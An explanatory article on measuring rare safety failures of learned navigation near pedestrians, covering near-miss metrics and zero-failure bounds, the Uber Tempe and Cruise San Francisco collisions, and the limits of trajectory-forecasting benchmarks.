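# Safety assurance for learned navigation near pedestrians, and how rare failures are measured

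## How learned systems steer around people, and what counts as a failure

Safety assurance for navigation near pedestrians means showing, with evidence, that a self-driving machine will hurt passersby rarely enough for its intended use. These machines include driverless cars, sidewalk delivery robots and hospital carts. Most now use machine learning in at least one step between sensing and moving, so engineers fit part of the software to recorded or simulated examples instead of writing out its rules. This works well on average, but the rare failures are a problem. A robot that touches one person in every 10,000 it passes has a 95% chance of completing a 500-pass trial without touching anyone. At 200 passes a day after the trial, it would touch someone about every seven weeks.

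### Two designs, and where learning enters

One common design is a chain of modules. Detection finds people in a camera image or lidar scan (lidar measures distance with laser pulses). Tracking links those detections over time to estimate each person's position and velocity. Forecasting uses these estimates to predict where each person will be over the next few seconds, and planning searches for a motion that makes progress toward the goal while staying clear of the predicted positions. A controller then turns the chosen motion into steering and speed commands.

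Neural networks now do most of the detection and much of the forecasting. Tracking usually still relies on the Kalman filter, a hand-derived formula that combines an object's predicted position with its measured one. The last steps can be classical or learned. *VIGOR-MPC* (2026), a paper on vision-guided control, separates pipelines in which a classical controller carries out the plan from those in which a neural network also does that, trained by imitation, by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward) or by a mixture of the two.

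A chain is attractive because engineers can inspect it at every hand-off, but errors at one stage carry into the next. Pulicken, Nanwani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Risk It!* that a tracker has to match detections over time before anyone can estimate a velocity, and that these estimates are unreliable when people are half hidden in a crowd. In *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, a review of roadside safety measurement, Salah, Li and Wang (2026) add that a system can score well on the usual detection and tracking benchmarks and still lose the track just when two parties are working out who goes first.

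The other common design is a single learned policy, one network that takes in sensor readings and puts out a motion command. Examples range from early networks that copied human drivers to large video-and-language models trained on the driving of whole fleets. *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (2026), a survey, covers robot versions that use lidar alone and others that add camera images. A single network loses no information in a hand-off between modules, but it also provides no intermediate prediction to inspect, because what the policy has learned about where people will walk exists only as network weights. Shen, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments*, list safety verification among the open problems of learned planners generally.

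Many real systems fall somewhere in between. Shen and colleagues describe a robot that classifies its surroundings by how near the moving obstacles are, then switches between a simple controller, a learned planner and an emergency policy. Pulicken and colleagues' planner skips detection and tracking. It forecasts which patches of floor will be occupied and estimates how close each candidate path would come to an obstacle, and a conventional search then picks the path.

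### Counting encounters and measuring closeness

An encounter is a continuous period in which a machine and a person are close enough to affect each other's motion. A robot that passes twelve people one after another has had twelve encounters, while one that follows a single person for three minutes has had one.

Clearance is the distance between the machine's body and the person's at one moment. For a round robot, Pulicken and colleagues subtract the robot's radius from the distance between its centre and the nearest occupied point, so a distance of 0.65 m and a radius of 0.30 m give a clearance of 0.35 m. A clearance of zero or less means contact. If the readings over an encounter are 1.4, 0.6, 0.35 and 0.9 m, the minimum clearance is 0.35 m. A close approach is an encounter whose minimum clearance falls below a stated margin, whether or not the two touch. The choice of margin matters a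 lot, since this encounter counts with a margin of 0.5 m but not with one of 0.3 m. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) uses two distances from the study of personal space, 0.45 m for "intimate" and 1.2 m for "personal", which describe comfort more than danger.

Displacement error, the metric for forecasts and plans, is the distance between predicted or planned positions and recorded ones. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean over the whole horizon, and final displacement error (FDE) is the error at the end of it. If a forecast misses by 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 m at one, two, three and four seconds, ADE is 1.6 ÷ 4 = 0.4 m and FDE is 0.9 m. Neither metric depends on where the error occurs. Pulicken and colleagues note that a mistake far from the robot's path may hardly matter, while a small one near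 the closest point of an encounter can change which path the planner should choose. A system can therefore have a low average error on a real benchmark and still handle some encounters badly.

Testers usually measure displacement error in an open-loop test, which compares the system's outputs with a recording. If the planner's chosen position is 0.3 m to the left of where the recorded driver went, the test logs an error of 0.3 m and starts the next comparison from the recorded position. In a closed-loop test, the system acts and the tester scores what follows, so ten such errors in the same direction put the machine 3 m off course, in front of people who may react to it.

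Most trials produce too few collisions for a useful count, so researchers grade near misses with surrogate safety measures such as clearance and time to collision (TTC). TTC is the time until contact if both parties keep their present velocity, so a robot and a pedestrian 6 m apart and closing at 3 m/s have a TTC of 2 s. *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (Jafari, Tsai and Liu, 2026) explains why distance alone is not enough. People walk at similar speeds, about 1 to 1.5 m/s, so distance indicates urgency fairly well between walkers. Robots travel at a wider range of speeds, and a 1 m gap closes in 1 s at a closing speed of 1 m/s but in 0.25 s at 4 m/s.

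On a sidewalk, where people come from all angles, two definitions of TTC part company. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of such measures, defines it as the first moment at which the predicted gap reaches zero, and as infinity if it never does. Jafari and colleagues use a projected version, the distance divided by the rate at which that distance is shrinking:

projected TTC = |d|² ÷ (d · v)

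where d points from the pedestrian to the robot and v is the pedestrian's velocity minus the robot's. Put a parked robot 3 m east and 4 m north of a woman who is walking due east at 1 m/s. The formula gives 25 ÷ 3, or about 8.3 s, yet she will pass 4 m south of the robot and the strict TTC is infinite. The projected version errs toward alarm, which may be the right way to err, but a table of TTC values needs to say which one it holds.

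Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one party leaving a spot and the other reaching it. If a pedestrian steps off a patch of crosswalk at 10.0 s and a car's bumper reaches it at 11.2 s, the PET is 1.2 s. Both times are observed, so PET doesn't require assuming constant velocity. But the value is known only after the event, so, as Salah and colleagues stress, an observed PET can be used to assess a recording but not to warn of that same event.

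Thresholds for both measures vary. Salah and colleagues give 1.5 s as a common TTC threshold and cite a study that settled on 1.15 s; for PET they report limits of up to 6 s. Near-miss counts from different studies are therefore seldom comparable. Failure rates also depend on the denominator, exposure, which can be measured in miles, hours or encounters. Two close approaches in 400 encounters is a rate of 0.5%, or one per 25 miles if the machine travelled 50 miles. Converting between the two rates requires knowing how many people the machine met per mile.

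None of these quantities measures harm, which is why Salah and colleagues keep potential severity separate from exposure and imminence. Elementary mechanics gives a sense of how much severity can vary between impacts that a results table may each count as one "collision". If a machine of mass M moving at speed u strikes a standing person of mass m and the two move on together, the person's speed increases by u × M ÷ (M + m). For a 50 kg robot at 2 m/s and a 70 kg adult, the increase is 0.8 m/s, which is like a hard shove and can still break an eighty-year-old's hip. For an 1,800 kg car hitting the same adult at 10 m/s, it is 9.6 m/s.

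### The mean of the worst fraction

In ten imagined encounters, the minimum clearances are 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.8 m. The mean is 1.0 m, which seems comfortable.

A quantile is the value that a stated fraction of cases does not exceed. Two of the ten clearances are 0.3 m or less, so the 20% quantile is 0.3 m. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure borrowed from finance, is the mean of the worst fraction of cases. Smaller clearances are worse, so the worst 20% are 0.1 m and 0.3 m, and the CVaR is their mean, 0.2 m.

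If the worst encounter instead ends in contact, its clearance falls from 0.1 m to 0. The overall mean falls only from 1.00 to 0.99 m and the quantile does not change, but the mean of the worst 20% falls by a quarter, from 0.20 to 0.15 m. Some planners try to keep CVaR small because it is sensitive to outcomes beyond the quantile. Shen and colleagues describe one, by Hakobyan and Yang, that uses CVaR to evaluate every branch of its path search. Planners usually first convert clearance into a loss, such as the shortfall below a required buffer. With a 0.5 m buffer, the original list has shortfalls of 0.4 m and 0.2 m and eight zeros, so the mean of the worst 20% is 0.3 m.

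The measure needs a lot of data. The worst 1% of 1,000 encounters is ten encounters, but the worst 1% of 100 is just one, so repeating a trial that small could easily give a very different number.

### What a record without failures can prove

Suppose there is nothing in the tail yet, and a system has come through n encounters without a failure. The failure rate need not be zero. If each encounter fails with probability p, and the encounters are independent, the chance that all n go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would still turn up 5% of the time:

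(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Three hundred encounters without a failure put the limit at 1%. Lowering it to one in a million takes three million encounters without a failure. If one of the n encounters is a failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

*MPPI Planning with Gaussian Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (Mundane, 2026) reports no collisions in 300 randomised simulated corridor crossings, 100 at each of three crowd densities. The planner is not learned; it samples candidate paths and penalises those that enter the space ahead of a moving person. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the collision rate is about 1% per crossing for that even mix of crowds. For the densest crowd alone, with 100 crossings, the limit is 3%, so the reported 0% is compatible with one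 collision in every 33 dense crossings.

Even that limit holds only if the encounters are independent and n was fixed without looking at the results. Encounters are independent if, once the failure rate is known, the outcome of one doesn't help predict the next. Random draws in a simulator come close to this. On a street, ten people may cross past the same parked van in the same low sun, so the same glare affects the camera in all ten encounters. If 300 encounters came from 30 such scenes, and every encounter in a scene had the same outcome, the effective n would be 30 and the limit would be 10%. Fixing n without looking at the results matters because a failure-free stretch picked out of a longer record is very weak evidence of a low failure rate.

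The other assumption is that the software, sensors and speeds stay the same, and that the same kinds of people behave in the same ways. Strictly, retraining the network resets n to 0. In Mundane's simulation, the planner received every pedestrian's exact position and velocity, and the pedestrians moved in straight lines or circles that matched its forecasts, so the 1% doesn't carry over to a hallway with real people in it. This problem is common. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026), a paper on learned navigation in dense crowds, notes that many demonstrations in this field never test crowds denser than those used in development.

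In safety engineering, an operational design domain is the stated set of conditions (places, speeds, light, weather) in which a system's makers intend it to work. Evidence gathered on dry sidewalks by day supports claims only about those conditions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. A zero-failure bound can be part of that evidence, but the argument must also show why the bound's assumptions hold.

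### Caution against progress

Any planner can reduce the risk of collision by making the robot wait, but at some point the waiting becomes a failure too. Roboticists call the extreme case the freezing robot problem. Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024), in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, quote the 2010 definition, in which a complex enough scene means "the planner decides that all forward paths are unsafe", and the robot stops or makes pointless manoeuvres.

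Each forecast of a pedestrian's path has an uncertain region around it that widens with time, and a cautious planner keeps out of all these regions. With enough people, the regions join up and cover the floor, leaving the robot no clear path. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats an argument from earlier work that even perfect forecasts of each individual would not solve this, because people make room for one another and a planner without a model of that cooperation cannot count on it. Sun and colleagues illustrate the point with a doorway wide enough for two. Before planning its own path, the robot forecasts that the pedestrian will walk straight through the middle, as he would if the robot were not there, so it swerves out of the way. The real pedestrian would probably have moved over so that both could pass.

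They also argue that performance degrades well before the robot stops moving. In one earlier experiment they cite, performance got three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, while in another the robot did not freeze completely until the density reached 0.55. A driverless car creeping across an intersection is a related failure.

Mundane's results show the trade-off between avoiding collisions and finishing on time. As the crowd thickened, the share of crossings in which the robot ran out of time (20 seconds) rose from 7% to 22% to 59%. A comparison planner that treated people as fixed obstacles never ran out of time, but it collided in 22%, 71% and 82% of crossings. The cautious planner is clearly better, but its zero collisions should be reported alongside the 59%, since a robot that hangs back also makes fewer of the tight passes in which a collision could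 occur. Mundane calls the waiting safe but suboptimal, which was true in that simulator. On a sidewalk, however, a stalled robot is an obstacle, and Francis and colleagues also count behaviour that leads people to injure themselves as a safety failure. For some users, stalling is the main defect. *Beyond Omakase* (2025), a study of guide robots for blind people, treats needless stopping as a continuing problem and looks at giving the user more control over the robot.

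Other planners make the opposite trade-off and keep moving by passing closer to people. In *EvoPlan* (2026), researchers raised the number of people walking around a simulated factory from zero to fifty. With ten people, the robot kept about 1 m of minimum clearance and hit nobody. Above roughly twice that density, no route stayed outside everyone's 1.2 m personal zone, and the robot passed people at intimate range. It spent under 2% of its time that close even in the densest crowd, but this average understates how much a close pass matters to the person involved.

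Shen and colleagues describe training methods that soften the penalty for collisions so that the policy moves more boldly through dense crowds. The obvious worry is that a bolder policy will make contact with pedestrians more often. A success rate alone cannot show whether this happens, because the failures may include both collisions and timeouts. For example, Pulicken and colleagues' planner succeeded in 85 of 100 simulated runs among 45 pedestrians, meaning that it reached its goal within 90 seconds without a collision. Their results table does not separate the other 15 runs into collisions and timeouts.

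## Two robotaxi collisions: Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Five and a half years later, in San Francisco, another car threw a woman into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Investigators of both collisions published enough of the cars' logs for readers to follow the failures almost step by step.

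### Tempe: the forecasts

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and recommends changes. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car first detected the woman 5.6 s before impact, when it was about 107 m away and had a clear line of sight.

Uber's software sorted detected objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". To forecast an object's path, it combined the object's past positions with a goal that depended on its class. It normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It gave an object classed as "other" no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's past positions. A shortened version of the log follows.

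| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Class | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the left lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
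| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software needed two positions to calculate a velocity, but after each reset it had only one, so it usually predicted that the object would stay still. If the classification lasted until a later reading, the software could use a fraction of a second of history and the goal assigned to that class. For both vehicles and bicycles, the goal was to travel along the lane, at right angles to the direction she was walking. Neither kind of forecast included sideways motion, so the software processed her steady crossing as a series of unrelated objects that were either stationary or moving up the road.

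On paper, keeping her earlier positions would have been enough to predict the collision, even if the system had misclassified her throughout. Based on the road measurements, she was about 3 m from the median at first detection and about 6 m from it 1.7 s later, a speed of roughly 1.8 m/s. If she continued at that speed in the same direction for the remaining 3.9 s, she would be 13 m from the median, inside the car's lane, just as the car arrived.

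Classifying the woman as a pedestrian would have helped only partly, because Uber had not designed the software to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. The software could still have projected her path from her measured velocity, but only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

### Tempe: the brakes and the operator

At 1.5 s before impact, the software planned to steer around the object to the right. By 1.2 s that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. This triggered a one-second delay that Uber called action suppression, which it had added because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when there was no need. During the delay, the software rechecked the hazard without braking for it or alerting the operator. Afterward, it could brake hard only if that would prevent the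 collision altogether. Hard braking would not have prevented it, so 0.2 s before impact the car sounded an alarm and began planning a gentle slowdown. It hit her at 39 mph.

Removing the delay alone would not have reduced the impact speed much. The software also limited the build-up of braking to 5 m/s³, so it needed 1.4 s to reach its maximum deceleration of 7 m/s². A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that braking from 1.2 s before impact would have cut the impact speed only to about 35 mph under that limit, and to about 23 mph under the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later. The delay was probably less damaging than the combination of two other choices. The software was designed not to brake solely to reduce the severity of a collision, and its limit on braking build-up made such a reduction nearly impossible.

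The Volvo's own emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. With the factory braking on, the car avoided her in 17, mostly by slowing enough for her to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These figures are favourable because the simulation assumed ideal sensors. However, when Thatcham Research, a British testing body, re-enacted the crash on a closed course, the standard car also either missed the dummy or slowed markedly.

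Only the operator could still have prevented the collision, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds before impact, and began to steer 0.02 s before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors were Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's light oversight of testing.

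Uber contributed heavily to the operator's inattention. People are bad at watching for rare failures, and the agency cites research showing that they get worse as automation improves. Uber had nevertheless cut the crew from two to one about five months before the crash. Its cars had inward-facing cameras, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked hers. Its self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

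The unstable classification was a component error of a kind the NTSB thought any developer should expect. Discarding the history, leaving out midblock crossings, delaying the brakes and disabling Volvo's system were design decisions. Relying on one unsupervised person to compensate for all of them was an organisational failure.

### Tempe: the scores and the changes

A detection score would have counted the woman's detection as a success, since the sensors picked her up 5.6 s before impact and never lost her for long. Average displacement error would hardly have changed. If a forecast treats someone walking at 1.8 m/s as stationary, its average error over the positions 1, 2 and 3 s ahead is 3.6 m. Adding one such forecast to 999 others that average 0.5 m of error raises the mean from 0.500 to 0.503 m.

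Uber's earlier collision record also gave little warning of the Tempe crash. Its fleet had logged 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. None involved an Uber car hitting a person. The fleet had also driven this route about 50,000 times. If those had been independent runs of unchanged software, which they were not, 50,000 runs without a pedestrian collision would imply a rate of at most about six such collisions per 100,000 runs. It is unknown how many of the runs included someone crossing midblock in the dark. The city later counted 66 pedestrians on that stretch in 24 hours, though a nearby concert had probably raised the number.

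Counting how often the software reclassified each object would have singled out the pedestrian in Tempe. A staged test with a dummy pushing a bicycle across the road would have exposed the same problem. Uber used a similar setup to train its operators on a closed course, with motorised dummies that stepped out away from crosswalks, but its software had no goal to assign to pedestrians who crossed there.

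Uber stopped road testing the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later. When testing resumed that December, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, the software kept an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for midblock crossings and braked immediately, even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Each car carried two employees and a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away, and a new safety department took over training and operational safety. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that Uber had planned some of its changes before the crash. It also describes Uber's own test of the newer software on sensor data from the crash, a case the company was certain to have studied. The software classified the woman correctly at 88 m and began braking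 more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

The NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle standards, require developers to submit safety self-assessments, which were voluntary at the time. The NTSB also asked Arizona to require and review an application before allowing tests. Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer, in December 2020.

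### San Francisco: two impacts

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan and a Cruise car in the lane to its right pulled away from a green light near Fifth and Market Streets. A woman was crossing against the signal in the crosswalk on the far side. She walked clear of the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's, and the Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking.

The details come from an engineering analysis by the firm Exponent and a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on Cruise's dealings with regulators, both commissioned and published by Cruise (2024). Until the Nissan hit the woman, her crossing would have looked unremarkable in a log of near misses. She had left the Cruise car's lane about 2.4 s before the Nissan hit her, and the Cruise car was slightly behind the Nissan, so the post-encroachment time was a little over 2.4 s.

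Cruise's software had tracked the woman and the Nissan accurately, and its forecasts for the two were consistent with a collision. But the planner compared each forecast only with the Cruise car's path. It did not account for what might happen in the Cruise car's lane if the woman and the Nissan collided.

The Cruise car was travelling at 17.6 mph and accelerating when the Nissan struck the pedestrian. The Nissan carried her on its hood and roof for about 1.7 s before she landed face down in front of the Cruise car, which was then 6.55 m away and travelling at 18.4 mph. The Cruise car reached 19.1 mph, started to brake 0.25 s before contact and hit her at 18.6 mph, 0.78 s after she landed.

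Exponent calculated that a braking command would have prevented the Cruise car from hitting the pedestrian only if it had come at least 0.78 s before contact, which was when she landed. People typically take 1.1 to 1.6 s to react even to a hazard they expect, so a human driver would probably have hit her too. Exponent also suggests that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact, but this fits poorly with its own figures. The Nissan hit her 2.9 s before the Cruise car did, so the software had about two seconds after that impact to command braking in time.

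### San Francisco: the pull-over

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated which side of the car had been hit and how severe the impact was, then chose how to stop. It would make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but after a side impact it would pull over to the outermost lane to get out of traffic.

The software located the impact from the tracked positions of objects just before contact. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that the lidar detected only one raised leg, bent out toward the next lane. Her tracked position was therefore wrong, and the software recorded a side impact. The car's left front wheel went over her. The car came to rest 1.78 s after first contact, stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then moved off to pull over. It was already in the outermost lane, but Cruise's map mislabelled the lane edge, so the software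 rejected the spot. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), at up to 7.7 mph.

The drag ended because the left rear wheel's rotation had drifted out of step with the others. This wheel fault triggered an immediate stop 5.8 s after first contact, and the car came to its final rest three seconds later. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them. According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without looking.

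The false position and the mislabelled map were component errors. Unlike in Tempe, unstable classification made no difference to the response, because after a collision the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible person. The design decision to let the car move after the collision looks worse for this reason, since the software was already treating what the car had hit as a possible person and had estimated that person's position from a brief view of one leg.

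Cruise described the San Francisco collision as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. That record is some evidence of how often its cars hit people, but almost none of how they respond afterward. The response after a collision has to be measured per collision, and there had been no earlier collisions that injured a pedestrian. Collision rates from simulation usually have the same gap, because a run that ends at first contact cannot show a car dragging someone. A staged test that continued after contact, with a dummy under the bumper, could have exposed the fault.

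### San Francisco: disclosure and consequences

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the drag, including some who briefed officials that day. They planned to show officials the full video without explaining it. Quinn Emanuel found that connection problems probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video properly, and that nobody in those meetings mentioned the drag. Executives were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed Cruise for the first impact. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof of an intent to deceive. The firm was working for Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and did not interview the regulators.

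Koopman (2024) analysed the crash from the same two documents and describes the lawyers' part as largely about who knew what and who told whom. Both reviews excluded Cruise's wider safety processes, so they explain the organisational failure after the crash much better than what happened before it, such as how the pull-over rule was approved or why nobody caught the map error.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, saying the company had not disclosed the drag. NHTSA opened an investigation, and Cruise recalled its cars to change the software that handled collisions. The state's utilities commission ordered the company to show why it should not face sanctions. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), chief executive Kyle Vogt resigned, nine other executives lost their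 jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi programme in December 2024.

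## Trajectory benchmarks: what average displacement error leaves out

Researchers usually rank pedestrian forecasters by their displacement error on shared recordings of people walking. The classic recordings are ETH and UCY, two sets of street video named after universities in Zurich and Cyprus. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (Taiwo and Ekechi, 2026) uses three of the scenes, which together show 898 pedestrians in about 31 minutes of video. A fixed camera filmed each scene from above, with no robot in view, and annotators marked people's positions by hand every 0.4 s.

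A forecaster gets the first few seconds of a person's path and has to continue it. A woman standing at a kerb may wait or step out, so many forecasters offer several guesses. The usual convention, best-of-K, scores only the closest of the K guesses:

minADE = min over k of (1/T) × Σ |x(t) − x̂(k, t)|

Here x(t) is the recorded position at step t, x̂(k, t) is the position in guess k, and T is the number of steps. Driving benchmarks usually set K to 1 or 6, and papers on ETH/UCY often use 20.

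Suppose six predictions of a pedestrian's path have average errors of 0.2, 1.1, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4 and 3.1 m. The minADE is the smallest of these, 0.2 m, but a robot's planner can't identify the closest prediction in advance. If it relies on the most probable prediction, and that is the one with the 2.4 m error, the robot will steer around a place where the pedestrian won't be and may steer into the pedestrian. The score would still be 0.2 m, because minADE ignores the probabilities and the other five predictions, however absurd they are. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections* (Avineri, Gil and Aperstein, 2026) cites a doctoral thesis by Dendorfer that makes this complaint. A cautious planner that avoided all six predicted paths would keep out of space that nobody was going to use, which can make a robot freeze.

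### A better mean with a worse tail

Even without best-of-K scoring, a forecast like the one in Tempe barely changes the average error, and the average can also rank forecasters in the wrong order. Suppose two forecasters each make one guess in each of 1,000 encounters. Forecaster A misses by 0.30 m every time. Forecaster B misses by 0.20 m in 990 encounters and by 5 m in the other ten. B's mean error is (990 × 0.20 + 10 × 5) ÷ 1,000 = 0.248 m, so B ranks higher, even though its error averages 5 m in the worst 1% of encounters and A's is still 0.30 m.

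The ten bad forecasts add only 4.8 cm to B's mean. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) reports that 8 cm separates the top 20 entries on Waymo's forecasting leaderboard. Gaps of that size could easily hide a tail like B's.

A small test may miss rare failures altogether. One of the UCY scenes, Zara01, has 148 annotated people. If B makes a bad forecast for 1% of people, independently, the chance that it makes none in the whole scene is 0.99¹⁴⁸, or about 23%.

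Average displacement error also ignores the direction of the error. Suppose a robot predicts that a pedestrian will pass with 0.8 m of clearance, but the forecast is off by 0.5 m to one side. The clearance is 0.3 m if she walks closer to the robot's path than predicted, and 1.3 m if she walks farther from it. The displacement error is 0.5 m in both cases, but only the first is a close approach under most margins.

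### Static and dynamic error

Doubts about displacement error go back several years. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* that the entry with the best open-loop score in a 2023 planning competition did poorly when it controlled a simulated car. Another group later matched the best open-loop results on a popular benchmark with a small network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about anyone else on the road.

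In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation. In a recording, the car's movements are fixed, whatever the forecaster predicts. On a street, the forecast affects what the car does, and people respond to the car, so the forecaster is predicting behaviour that it helped to cause. The paper calls the average displacement error (ADE) on a fixed recording static ADE. Dynamic ADE is the same calculation on forecasts made while the car drives with that forecaster among simulated road users who react to it.

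The researchers tested eight forecasters, ranging from a constant-velocity model to modern neural networks. They paired each with two planners, a simple one that treated the forecasts as certain and a more sophisticated one that allowed for uncertainty and for people's responses. In each experiment, they ran every forecaster in 50 scenarios with simulated pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. They had trained the forecasters on data from the same simulator, so a mismatch between training and test streets could not explain the results.

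Static ADE had no significant relation to driving performance with either planner, and with the sophisticated planner the trend was for larger errors to accompany better driving. Dynamic ADE tracked driving performance much more closely. The researchers attributed 77.0% of the inconsistency between static error and driving performance with the simple planner, and 70.3% with the sophisticated one, to the feedback missing from recordings. Allowing for multiple guesses also explained 70% with the simple planner, so the two effects must overlap and their percentages can't be added.

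Prediction speed also mattered. When the simulator ran in real time, the constant-velocity rule beat every neural network in the test because it took only about a millisecond, which left the sophisticated planner more time to search.

They also found that the spread of a forecaster's errors was only weakly related to how well the car drove, but this is weak evidence that rare, large errors don't matter. Their driving score averaged safety with speed and smoothness, so a car could make up for close passes by going faster. Because the sophisticated planner rarely hit anything, the safety part measured the share of time that anyone was within 1 m of the car, and a few collisions would barely change the score.

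### Whether a lower error means fewer collisions

Bouzidi and colleagues looked at collisions directly. They tested two planners with three published neural forecasters, a smaller version of each, simple constant-motion rules, and a perfect forecaster that read the future from the recording. One planner used only the most probable forecast for each road user. The other, a contingency planner, prepared for several forecasts at once and delayed choosing between them for as long as it could.

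The 50 test scenes lasted 15 s each and included merges, intersections and pedestrian crossings. The table gives the number of scenes in which the car caused a collision. The errors are best-of-six averages from the same scenes.

| Forecaster | Error (m) | Collisions, single-forecast planner | Collisions, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Wayformer | 0.87 | 7 | 3 |
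| Wayformer, small | 0.88 | 5 | 2 |
| MTR | 0.94 | 6 | 4 |
| MTR, small | 0.98 | 8 | 1 |
| Autobot | 1.07 | 7 | 4 |
| Autobot, small | 1.18 | 7 | 2 |

The choice of planner affected collisions far more than the choice of forecaster. Even with perfect forecasts, the single-forecast planner collided in six of the 50 scenes, so forecast error did not cause all of its collisions. Among the neural forecasters, collisions do not fall steadily as error decreases in either column. The counts are too small to rank the forecasters by safety, since a difference between one collision and four in 50 scenes could easily be due to chance. But these results are no reason to expect that reducing forecast error by a few centimetres will prevent collisions.

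Large errors do matter. The contingency planner's overall driving score was lowest with the constant-motion rules, at 0.748 out of 1, compared with 0.790 to 0.850 with the neural forecasters. A forecaster's consistency from one moment to the next also seemed to matter for the single-forecast planner, which drove jerkily when the most probable forecast kept changing. Tran and colleagues had found that consistency had little effect, so its importance may depend on the planner. The test was only half closed-loop, because the car acted on its own plans but other road users followed their recordings and couldn't react. It therefore lacked the feedback that Tran and colleagues had emphasised.

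Wang and colleagues compared complete planners instead of forecasters. They collected published results for seven planners with both a displacement error and a driving score from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test on short simulated routes. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with a higher driving score and 0 would mean no relation. The correlation is not statistically significant, and the values they list give about −0.14. The planner with the lowest error, 0.73 m, had the second-worst driving score, while the planner with the best driving score had an error of 0.92 m.

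However, Wang and colleagues cite Waymo's work on a single family of networks, in which open-loop loss and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way as the company increased data and computing power. Open-loop error may therefore help a developer compare versions of one design, even if it is a poor guide to which of two different designs drives better.

### Replay scores that fall to zero on a collision

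NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, replaces distance from the recorded driver with a set of safety checks. It takes the planner's 4 s trajectory, replays everyone else's recorded movements around it, and calculates a score for the scene:

score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) ÷ 12

NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision, and DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if it leaves the road. Either failure makes the score for that scene 0, regardless of the other terms, which measure time to collision, comfort and progress.

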